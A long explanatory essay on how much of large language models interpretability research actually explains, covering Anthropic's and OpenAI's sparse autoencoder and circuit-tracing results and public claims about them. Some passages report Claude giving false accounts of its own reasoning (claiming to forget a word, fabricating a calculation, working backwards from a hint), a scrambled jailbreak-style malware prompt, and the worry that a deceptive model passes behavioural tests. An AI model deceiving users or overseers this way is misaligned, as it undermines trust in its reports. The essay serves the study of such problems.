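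Another participant disagreed. He thought the firm had told governments a barefaced lie, and he saw no evidence that Anthropic's publicity had misled the firm.

The critics of Casper's example have the better argument on the a16z case. The finding he quoted dates from May 2024, so it cannot have influenced a letter written in November 2023. Anthropic's remark about engineering, from October 2023, came early enough, but there is no documentary evidence that anyone at the firm had read it, and it was a much weaker claim than "resolved". More cautious wording would also have made no difference to a signatory who had not read the letter he was signing.

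That does not refute Casper's general point about what happens to research after publication. The finding he quoted is true if "interpretable features" means some features, and a specialist will read it that way, but a legislator could easily take it to mean that large models are now interpretable. A few extra words in the headline, such as the share of the model's behaviour that the features account for, would make that misreading less likely. This is easy when researchers know the share, but in 2024 they mostly did not. "Writing defensively" also protects mainly against careless readers, and it is unclear how much it would help against someone who wants a particular conclusion. The dispute over a16z was partly about whether the firm had been careless or dishonest. Casado's admission in June did not settle this, because he may not have known of the error when it was made.

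### The two parliamentary committees

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published its report in February 2024, before either Alexander's item or Lovely's posts, so the rebuttals came too late to inform it. techUK lists the choice between open and closed models among the report's subjects. The firm's claim would have mattered most there if the committee had believed it, but nobody has shown that it did. Committees receive evidence from many organisations with opposing interests, and submitting a statement does not show what the members made of it.

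The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee finished its own inquiry into AI governance in May 2024 and took the opposite view to the firm's. It called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge posed by AI. The committee argued that public policy and the scientific method both depend on being able to examine the reasons for a decision and test whether they are sound. This may be impossible with neural networks, even when their predictions are very good. The committee also doubted that the usual safeguard, having a person make the final decision, would always be enough. It therefore put more weight on testing what models produce.

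This report also came out before Lovely's posts, so it did not draw on the admissions of Carmack and Casado. The committee had already listed the black box among twelve challenges for policymakers in August 2023, before a16z wrote to Biden.

The Commons committee made a different kind of overstatement. It wrote that the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendations "may be strictly unknowable", while most interpretability researchers would have said only that it was unknown. The committee hedged with "may" and limited the remark to some kinds of AI, but the distinction still affects policy. A government has little reason to fund interpretability research if the reasoning can never be known, and should rely on testing, as the committee proposed. If the reasoning is just not known yet, regulators have to rely on testing for now, but research could eventually give them something better.

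## 2024: counting the features that had not been found

In May and June 2024, Anthropic and then OpenAI used sparse autoencoders on models they were selling. Researchers had previously tried the method only on fairly small models. Each study extracted millions of features and gave the researchers reason to think they had missed most of the features in the model. Estimates of understanding were now based on measurements, though the two companies measured different things.

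### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They studied the exact version that customers were using. Anthropic called the work "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain*, 2024). The claim was fair if limited to production models, because Google DeepMind had already looked inside Chinchilla, a large research model.

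The team looked in detail at only one place, halfway through the network, where they recorded the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream is smaller than the layers of neurons, so the work took less computation, and the team expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. Some features are probably spread over several layers, and the running total at that point includes the parts added by earlier layers but not those added by later ones.

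The team trained three autoencoders, with room for about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Researchers call such a set of features a dictionary. They choose its size before training, and some of the places in it may never be used. To count the unused ones, the team ran ten million tokens through each autoencoder and classed a feature as "dead" if it never activated.

| Places in the dictionary | Dead features | Working features (approx.) |
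|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest autoencoder found about 12 million features, although it had room for 34 million. The difference matters because people kept citing the feature count, as Amodei did in April 2025. In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations at the one point studied, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

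Many of the features had a clear meaning. The best known responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the autoencoder on text alone. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team turned it up on correct code, Claude produced a false error message. When they turned it down on faulty code, Claude printed the result the code would have given without the fault.

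These experiments are stronger evidence than OpenAI's neuron descriptions of 2023, because they tested what a feature does as well as what activates it. They come close to meeting the definition of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues use, since the researchers could predict a change in the model's behaviour and then produce it. But the researchers had picked these features for study and said the simplest ones were not representative. For a fairer comparison, they drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, describe each one and predict its activity. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features.

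It was harder to test whether a feature activates *every* time its concept comes up. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a collection of informal notes, describes an attempt in which another version of Claude searched 160,000 short passages for four of the concepts. Too few passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge to draw conclusions about that feature. The other three features did not match their labels perfectly, even though the team had chosen them as clear examples. There was also some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic.

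The autoencoders also found features for deception, scam emails and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into this, since a model trained on many stories about betrayal will naturally represent betrayal. In one small experiment, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, though a model of this type cannot forget a word on request. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers held that feature at twice its maximum activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not really forget. A single feature helped to expose a false answer, though the researchers already knew it was false.

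### The missing London boroughs

To find out how complete the dictionaries were, the team needed a list of things that Claude certainly knew. One of their lists was the boroughs of London. Claude could name them all, and in many areas it could name tens of streets as well. The team checked for features in three steps:

1. They gave Claude a short phrase containing the name and noted the five features that were most active at its end.
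2. They had Claude describe what each of these features responded to, using texts that activated it.
3. A person judged whether any of the descriptions picked out that particular thing as the most important part of the feature.

The third step was fairly strict. For Richard Feynman, a feature for "mid-20th century physicists such as Feynman" would fail, while one for such physicists and "especially" Feynman would barely pass. In the largest dictionary, the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

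The figure for London boroughs is one of the few from 2024 with a denominator that anyone can check. It is probably far too high as an estimate for the whole model, because people write about London boroughs a great deal. The same test on London's streets would presumably have given a much lower figure.

The team then measured how much a concept's frequency affected whether it had a feature. They took 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, and those that appeared rarely did not. The pattern was similar in all four categories, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

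A concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared slightly less often than once in *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, this was about once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. In his 2023 talk, Olah guessed that his own name might appear once in a hundred million words. A dictionary would need about 100 million working features for an even chance of having one for him, about eight times as many as the largest dictionary had.

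The rule has two weaknesses as a guide to what is missing. First, the autoencoder's training text was very similar to the text on which Anthropic had trained Claude, so a name that was rare in one was rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which rarity mattered. The autoencoder may have missed a feature that Claude had, or Claude may never have formed one. Second, a model can represent something without giving it its own feature. In their example, a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A missing borough feature therefore does not prove that the information was missing from the autoencoder's copy.

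### What a full inventory would cost

Templeton and colleagues did not say what percentage of the features they had found. They wrote that they had no estimate of the total, did not know how they would tell when they had found them all, and were not sure that this was the right way to think about the problem. But they thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short", meaning by a factor of a hundred or more. Finding all the features in every layer by the same method would take much more computing power than Anthropic had used to train Claude. Perrigo (2024), in *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, put the cost of that training in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

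The computing power needed for training rises so steeply because it depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of text the autoencoder reads. If, as Templeton and colleagues assume, an autoencoder has to encounter a feature a fixed number of times to learn it, rarer features require more text, in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A dictionary 100 times larger would need 100 times as much text and 10,000 times as much computing power to train.

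OpenAI's experiments the next month suggested that the compute needed would grow somewhat more slowly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that on GPT-4 the text needed to finish training grew only as the 0.65th power of the number of features. If that trend held, a dictionary 100 times larger would take about 2,000 times as much compute to train. They did not expect it to hold indefinitely, because each feature would eventually have almost no text left to learn from. On either calculation, a complete inventory of features was out of reach without a much more efficient method, as Templeton and colleagues said.

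Anthropic's October 2023 forecast that the main remaining obstacle would be engineering now looked only half right. The method ran on a large model and produced features with recognisable meanings. But finding all the features would take more compute than training the model, which is hardly just an engineering problem, and the researchers now called for better algorithms.

### GPT-4 with a tenth of its training

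Gao and colleagues published their study on 6 June 2024. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens of text. They used one of the newer designs without a sparsity penalty and added a training term that used dead features to reduce the remaining error. Only 7% of the features were dead at the end, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. OpenAI therefore had about 15 million working features from an autoencoder half the size of Anthropic's.

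They then put the autoencoder's copy in place of GPT-4's activations and measured the loss, here the model's error in predicting the next token. The usual way to report such a test compares the copy with a network in which all the activations are set to zero:

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the copy) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The copy scored 98.2% by this measure. Gao and colleagues put that figure in a footnote because they thought it misleading. Setting the activations to zero at this point in the network erases everything the earlier layers have computed and makes the predictions terrible, so almost any copy looks good by comparison. The researchers preferred to estimate the computing power needed to train a language model that predicts only as well as GPT-4 did with the copy in place. That was 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

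An example with invented numbers shows how both figures can describe the same result. Suppose the normal loss is 2.00, the loss with zeros is 12.00, and the loss with the copy is 2.18. The copy then recovers 9.82 of the 10 points of loss, or 98.2%. Now suppose a similar model trained with a tenth of the computing power also has a loss of 2.18. Using the copy then raises the loss as much as if OpenAI had trained the model with 90% less computing power.

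The small loss of accuracy converts to a large amount of computing power because training has steeply diminishing returns. A model learns the most common patterns of language with little compute, and each further improvement takes more than the last. The loss may also matter a great deal to users, since much of the difference between a frontier model and its predecessor comes from the later improvements.

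The 10% is a share of training compute and does not mean that OpenAI understands 10% of GPT-4. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can do far more than a tenth of what GPT-4 does. The test also measures only the copy and does not require anyone to understand the features. In this respect, 10% overstates how well GPT-4 is understood, because Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the company's summary for general readers, adds that many of the features activated with no clear pattern. The copy also replaced the activations at only one point, and copies at every layer would probably have reduced the model's performance more.

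Gao and colleagues also ran a test closer to what the public means by understanding, which measured how much performance a model would lose if it used only the parts that people can interpret. For each feature, a program wrote a simple rule describing a short pattern of tokens that should activate it. They then calculated the feature's activity from the rule alone, turned the results back into activations, and put these into the model. They reported this for GPT-2 small, not for GPT-4. The rules explained more of the model's predictions than pairs of neighbouring tokens did, which is a very low bar. The program could write only very simple rules, so better explanations might have scored higher, but the test shows that there was still a large gap between reproducing a model's activations well and explaining them well.

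Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders for the same quality of reconstruction, and they gained less from added features. If companies' models grew faster than their autoencoders, researchers would be able to account for a shrinking share of the models even as the number of known features rose.

### Olah's "dark matter"

In July 2024, Olah wrote a short note for other researchers in *Circuits Updates*, "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?". According to the collection's introduction, readers should treat the contents like remarks at a lab meeting. Olah wrote that his team had found 13 million features, slightly more than the 12 million that the dead-feature count implies, and that these seemed to be "only scratching the surface".

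Olah used San Francisco as an example. The dictionary had features for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there and which streets cross. Each neighbourhood must contain at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If each of these had a feature, there would be at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, and Olah thought probably more. He did not state a percentage, but his argument implies that the team had extracted at most about 1%.

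He compared the autoencoder to a telescope. Early autoencoders showed only the brightest stars, the common and important features, and better ones show fainter stars. But features below a certain frequency might never be found, because an autoencoder would need impossible amounts of text and computing power to learn them. Some might only help recall one memorised passage. Such features could be the great majority, and he suggested studying them indirectly, as astronomers study matter they cannot see. He left open whether someone would find a method that was orders of magnitude more efficient.

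In May, Olah had told the *New York Times*, in an article the Deccan Herald also ran as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, that the largest models probably contain billions of features, compared with the 10 million or so that Anthropic had found. That also comes to less than 1%. OpenAI wrote that fully mapping a frontier model might take "billions or trillions of features". The share covered by its own 16 million features depends on which guess is used, since 16 million is 1.6% of one billion but only 0.0016% of one trillion.

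All the estimates of the share found are small, but they all assume that a model has a separate feature for each thing it knows. Claude's knowledge of a coffee shop does not prove that it has a feature for that shop, because it might combine features for coffee, the neighbourhood and a few details of the name, just as two general features can together identify New York City. If models do this often, the true number of features is smaller than Olah supposed, and the share found is larger. The remaining work would not necessarily be easier, because researchers would have to explain the combinations.

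A dictionary containing 1% of a model's features could account for much more than 1% of what the model does. Olah noted that rare features matter less because they are uncommon. Templeton and colleagues speculated that feature frequencies might follow Zipf's law, as in the invented example of 1,000 features. If they do, the 13 million most common features out of 1.3 billion would account for about 79% of all appearances, so a dictionary with 1% of the features could quite plausibly explain 65% of the variance.

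Olah used "dark matter" for features too rare to find, while other researchers also use it for everything that an autoencoder fails to reproduce. The two overlap, but some of what an autoencoder misses may not be features at all. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to their errors, it matched much better if they assumed that part of the error would remain however large the autoencoder was. They suggested that this part might be noise, or some structure that a list of features cannot capture.

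### Public statements in May 2024

The numbers gave people more evidence to cite in public, but the two best-known statements that spring contained hardly any figures. Olah was optimistic about the direction of the research. Besides his remark that the scariest problem no longer looked like a roadblock, he told the *New York Times* that he was "really excited" about turning arguments over bias and safety into more productive discussions. In the Deccan Herald text, he also cautioned that interpretability was still far from solved, and that even a list of every feature would not be enough to fully understand how a model works. He told Perrigo that researchers might one day be able to tell whether models "actually are safe, or whether they just appear safe", but that this would take a lot of progress.

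Both his optimism and his caution fit the evidence. By May 2024 there was good evidence that the methods could work on large models, and there had been some progress on superposition. These were the two problems that had worried him most. But a newspaper reader could easily take "no longer a roadblock" to mean that little work remained. In July he wrote that there were five more hurdles, followed by the final challenge of understanding the network.

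An international panel gave a much less hopeful account in the same month. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) found that developers still understood little about how their general-purpose models worked, and called the techniques for explaining any given output "severely limited". Governments had commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its 75 expert contributors included advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, and the writing group included Anthropic's critic Stephen Casper. The report gave no figure for how little was understood, but its finding carries weight because the contributors disagreed about much else, including how likely the worst dangers were. The finding also concerned developers in general, so Anthropic's new features in one layer of one model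 would have given the contributors little reason to change it.

On 30 May, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who joined the AI for Good summit in Geneva by video. Thompson reminded Altman that he had said in an interview the year before that he would worry much less about AI if people could understand what was happening inside it, and asked whether OpenAI had solved this. "We certainly have not solved interpretability", Altman replied, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He was excited about several lines of research but said that none was close to solving the problem.

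Thompson then asked whether this was an argument against releasing new and more powerful models. Altman replied that nobody understands what happens in Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, yet people know that he can follow rules and can ask him to explain his thinking. He said that there were other ways to understand a system and that the behaviour of OpenAI's models was "extremely well characterized".

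Sundar Pichai had made the same comparison between AI and the human mind a year earlier, and it is partly right. People rely on each other, and on many medicines, without fully understanding how they work. Altman's reply would have been a good one if Thompson had argued that nobody should ever use a system they cannot explain.

But Thompson had asked about new and more powerful models, where the comparison helps much less. A company can test a model's behaviour only once the model exists, and even then the tests miss whatever the testers do not think of. OpenAI had just begun to train its next model. Earlier in the interview, Altman had predicted that it would be "hugely better in some areas and surprisingly not as much better in others". This fits a system whose behaviour nobody can yet characterise.

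Asking a model to explain itself is no substitute for understanding how it works, because models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, as Sam Bowman had warned. People also explain themselves badly, but we have known other people all our lives, they have brains like our own, and the law can hold them responsible. Altman weakened his own comparison between AI systems and human brains a few minutes later, when he said that it was a mistake to assume that AI systems think like humans, and that he tried to regard them as "an alien intelligence". If so, experience with human brains is little help in judging how far to trust them.

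In an undated information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*, Anthropic describes it as a fundamental problem for safety that "nobody understands how large language models work", and likens this to neuroscientists' ignorance of the brain. Anthropic uses the comparison to show how much is missing, whereas Altman used it to argue that the missing knowledge was less important than it seemed.

When Thompson asked about real progress in interpretability, Altman cited a competitor's work, the version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. A week later, OpenAI published its study of GPT-4. In the summary, Jeffrey Wu, Leo Gao and two colleagues wrote that engineers can assess and repair a car because they know the specifications of its parts. Nobody has such specifications for a neural network, they wrote, so "we cannot reason about AI safety the same way" as we do about car safety.

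## March to August 2025: how much circuit tracing could explain

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet listed millions of features but did not show how the model used them. Joshua Batson, who leads the circuits work on Anthropic's interpretability team, called this "very unsatisfying" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a lecture at Stanford in spring 2025. He wanted to know how the model recognised the Golden Gate Bridge and what it then did with that information.

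On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for answering such questions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method and tested it mostly on a small model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic was selling at the time. Batson's lecture took its title from the second paper, which is also the source of the "quarter of prompts" figure.

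### A more readable copy of the model

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. Circuit tracing keeps the attention layers and replaces the neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and reproduces the layer's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input. The transcoder can therefore stand in for the layer's computation.

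Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The substitute for the neurons' output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here a(1) is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) holds the fixed weights that determine what those features contribute at layer ℓ. Training balances reconstruction error against sparsity, as with a sparse autoencoder. Letting features write to many layers shortens the paths researchers have to follow. On a sample prompt about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when every layer had its own transcoder.

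The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so by this measure it reproduced a little under four-fifths of the neurons' output. The error for the small model was 11.5%.

A full replacement kept the original model's top prediction only about half the time, but that result comes from the small model and does not describe Claude. Ameisen and colleagues also tested only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement would probably have agreed with the original more often on ordinary text, which includes easier tokens.

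A substitute that agrees with the original model on only half the tokens is still a poor one. An error in an early layer changes what the later layers receive, and the errors build up. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the substitute in two ways. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the neurons' real output and the substitute's. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence of understanding, because the error terms would make it exact even if the features were useless.

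### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The researchers then draw an attribution graph. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph has nodes for the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. The strength of a connection from a source s to a target t is the activation of s multiplied by a weight:

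A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Once attention is fixed, these contributions add up to the target's total input. In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature receives 6 units from "Dallas" features, 1 from a "state" feature and 2 from an error node. The researchers can trace 7 of the 9 units further back, but not the other 2, because no connections lead into an error node.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They calculate how much each node influences the answer along all possible paths. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. In the invented example, "Dallas" supplies two-thirds of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "Austin", the path from Dallas through Texas accounts for 40% of the input to "Austin". The researchers then drop nodes with little total influence, which typically removes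 nine-tenths of the nodes and cuts the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. In the graph for one acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and accounted for 70% of the input to the important ones. Keeping 236 nodes would have accounted for 87%.

People do the last part by hand, labelling the features and grouping those that play the same role. Batson said the "Texas" group included features for Texas politics and for phrases like "everything's bigger in Texas". Besides the chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", the finished diagram shows "capital" activating a group that makes the model name some capital. He told his audience that the diagram was "like a cartoon".

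There are also direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. Someone watching the lecture asked whether the model was just associating words that often occur together. Batson replied that Houston often appears alongside Dallas too, and the model does not answer "Houston", so it must be using "capital" as well. He conceded that "capital" and "Dallas" might be enough to produce "Austin" without Texas.

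The diagram describes the substitute, so the researchers had to test it on Haiku itself. After settling the labels and groups, they pushed the activations of one group at a time below zero. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the group for naming a capital, and Haiku gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group for naming a capital and left "Texas" almost unchanged.

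The most convincing test replaced one state's features with another's. Lindsey and colleagues repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku output "Sacramento". Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, although some needed a stronger intervention.

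A simple association between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento", so there is good evidence that the intermediate step exists and affects the answer. It is less clear how much Haiku normally relies on that step, because the direct connections also contribute and the researchers pushed the features well outside their normal range.

### What the graphs leave out

Fixing the attention patterns simplifies the arithmetic, but a graph can then show only what information moved between tokens, not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Haiku continued with "Sally". The graph correctly traced this to the earlier "Sally" but did not show how the model picked that word. Earlier research on small models had already explained this by showing that some attention heads find a previous occurrence of the current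 word and copy what came after it.

The same gap appeared in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku chose B because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but not how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that in many cases this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

Error nodes can leave just as much unexplained. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data had included little text of this kind. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

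The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. By default, Haiku activates features for being unable to answer a question, and a well-known name switches them off. It therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented "Michael Batkin". When Haiku makes something up, it may be because these features failed to activate, and an ordinary graph would not include them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts containing known and unknown names.

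Even a clear account may predict the model's behaviour only roughly. For the sum 36 + 59, the researchers found that some paths in Haiku estimated the size of the answer while others worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When they suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98. This seemed to fit the account, because the tens digit stayed the same and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

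In broader tests, one feature's influence on another in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The researchers also made the same changes in the substitute and original models. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but diverged more with each further layer. In the case studies, the team usually tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which made confirmation easier. These results support the broad outline of the published mechanisms, but not every connection in a graph.

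### What "about a quarter" counted

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs provided "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they said the share was difficult to quantify precisely. The figure covers only prompts the researchers chose themselves, and it measures insight, which is less than a full explanation. Saying that Anthropic can explain a quarter of prompts omits both qualifications.

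The team did not draw its prompts at random from what people ask Claude. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the papers, concerns simple prompts of tens of words, and Anthropic wrote that it would have to improve the method to handle the thousands of words in a modern model's chain of reasoning. The share for everyday use would therefore probably have been well below a quarter. The people who built the method also judged what counted as "satisfying", and a stricter team could have reached a lower figure from the same graphs.

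Readers cannot work out the method's success rate from the published cases, because Lindsey and colleagues chose ones where it had worked. The method failed to give satisfying insight about three quarters of the time. The researchers called their examples "undoubtedly a biased sample" and described them as existence proofs. A single example can show that a model is able to reason through an intermediate step, but not how often it does so.

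The quarter of prompts where circuit tracing succeeded is also a limited guide to the other three-quarters, because tracing is more likely to succeed when attention plays a minor part in the answer and the transcoder has features for the relevant concepts. The failures may therefore involve different and perhaps less orderly kinds of computation.

In a case study on poetry, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They had expected to find no planning, but they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Haiku hadn't planned the other poems or the transcoder lacked features for the planned words.

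Lindsey and colleagues wrote that even in their successful cases, the discoveries they highlighted captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas diagram omits the error nodes and most of the active features, including many with obvious roles.

Anthropic estimated that interpreting the graph for a short prompt took "a few hours of human effort". Lindsey and colleagues reported that when the method succeeded, a trained person could often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, with further time needed for experiments. At two hours each, 1,000 graphs would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Each graph also explains only one output token. An answer of a few hundred words has hundreds of tokens, although researchers can concentrate on the few that matter most.

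### "A few percent" and "20%"

On the day the papers came out, *MIT Technology Review* published an interview-based article, *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model*. In it, Batson estimated that the team was looking at "a few percent of what's going on".

Batson's phrase suggests that he was estimating a share of all the computation in the model, though he gave no calculation. His estimate is compatible with the figure of a quarter, which is a share of prompts. Suppose that the researchers gain insight into 25% of prompts, and that each successful account covers a tenth of the computation behind the answer. They would then understand 2.5% of the computation across all prompts. The tenth is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real share.

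Batson's figure is also compatible with a transcoder that reproduces nearly four-fifths of the neurons' output. The transcoder does this automatically, and most of its 30 million features had never appeared in a graph that anyone had studied.

In August 2025, Anthropic published a video discussion between Batson, Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and Stuart Ritchie, who works on the company's research communications. One of the researchers said that "currently we've only 20% succeeded at that scientific project". The project was to find the right language and abstractions for talking about models. digifella's *Anthropic Discussion about how LLM think* (2026), a written summary of the video, attributes the surrounding passage to Lindsey. Lindsey compared the field to biology before anyone knew about cells or DNA. He said that for the other 80%, researchers had to borrow analogies from other fields,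 such as treating a model as a computer program or a little person.

Lindsey's 20% describes the progress of a science, so it is not a fivefold or tenfold increase on Batson's few percent from March. Researchers might have found many of the right concepts for describing models but applied them to very little of any one model, just as biologists understood what genes were long before they had read most of them. The 20% is also harder to test than the quarter, because nobody knows what the completed project would look like. If the field turned out to need concepts that nobody had thought of yet, Lindsey's estimate would have been too high. A year later, Batson wrote in a talk abstract, *Interpretability* (2026), that "we lack a strong theory" of how training gives rise to the structures his team had found.

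The same video apparently included a second 20% figure. According to *Interpretability*, a blog summary that looks machine-made, the team's microscope (Anthropic's name for its tracing tools) "works about twenty percent of the time". If the summary is accurate, this figure is a success rate per attempt, similar in kind and size to the quarter reported in March. Both were rough estimates, so the small difference between them doesn't indicate that the method had got worse.

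### "Cracked open"

Some headlines were much more confident than the researchers. IBM titled its article *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, and Ron Green, a co-founder of KUNGFU.AI, titled his blog post *Anthropic Cracks Open the Black Box of AI*. The articles themselves were more careful. Green wrote that it was hard to trace why a model gives a particular answer, and IBM described the work as a step towards models that people can understand.

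Other outlets were more cautious. TIME used "could" in its headline, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. TechSpot wrote that language models were still "one of the least understood mass-market technologies ever". In *Fast Company*, Mark Sullivan compared the results to snapshots that might one day connect into a broader picture. Batson told him that people might come to trust AI systems through experience with their outputs, but that he would be "a heck of a lot more comfortable" if researchers also understood what was happening inside.

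Anthropic bears little blame for the boldest headlines. It wrote in the first paragraph of its announcement that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Lindsey and colleagues gave the figure of a quarter near the beginning of their paper, before any of the case studies. These papers came close to the defensive writing that Stephen Casper had asked for a year earlier, but that did not restrain some of the headlines. Anthropic did supply some of the material for those headlines, though. It called its announcement "Tracing the thoughts of a large language model", and IBM's headline used Anthropic's microscope metaphor.

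Claims about what a model did not do need particular care. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation and gave an answer. Batson told Fortune (2025) that their techniques revealed "no evidence at all" that the calculation had taken place. This doesn't show that no calculation happened, because the method often misses part of what a model computes. The researchers had better evidence in a related case. When they gave Claude a wrong hint about the answer, they could see it working backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead to it.

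The same weakness limits the use of circuit tracing as a safety check. Lindsey and colleagues warned of "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that mattered for safety. They wrote that finding no problems would justify only a very modest change in estimates of the danger. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that tracing would expose 25% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If tracing finds nothing, the probability of danger falls only from 50% to about 43%. If tracing exposed 90% of dangerous models, the probability would fall to about 9%.

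## April 2025: "The Urgency of Interpretability" and its reception

In April 2025, about a month after Anthropic published its circuit-tracing papers, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability* on his personal website. He used the papers' results to make a case about policy. He admitted that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and argued that this had to change before AI became much more powerful.

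### Why Amodei thinks the ignorance is dangerous

Amodei begins with harmful behaviour that nobody intended. He argues that if developers cannot see a model's mechanisms, they cannot predict such behaviour with any confidence or rule it out. They do test models from outside, but these tests work badly for deception because a deceptive model would behave well during them. He compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is not a method anyone would rely on.

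Amodei also argued that ignorance of a model's workings hides both its dangerous tendencies and the evidence for them. As of April 2025, he knew of no solid evidence that models deceived people or sought power in real use, as opposed to experiments in which researchers had steered them towards it. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he could sympathise with both reactions. He thought interpretability research would be the most likely source of any "smoking gun".

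This explains why evidence of danger might be missing, but it is not evidence of danger, since a harmless model would produce none either. It does support interpretability research, because better tools would be useful whether or not models turned out to be dangerous.

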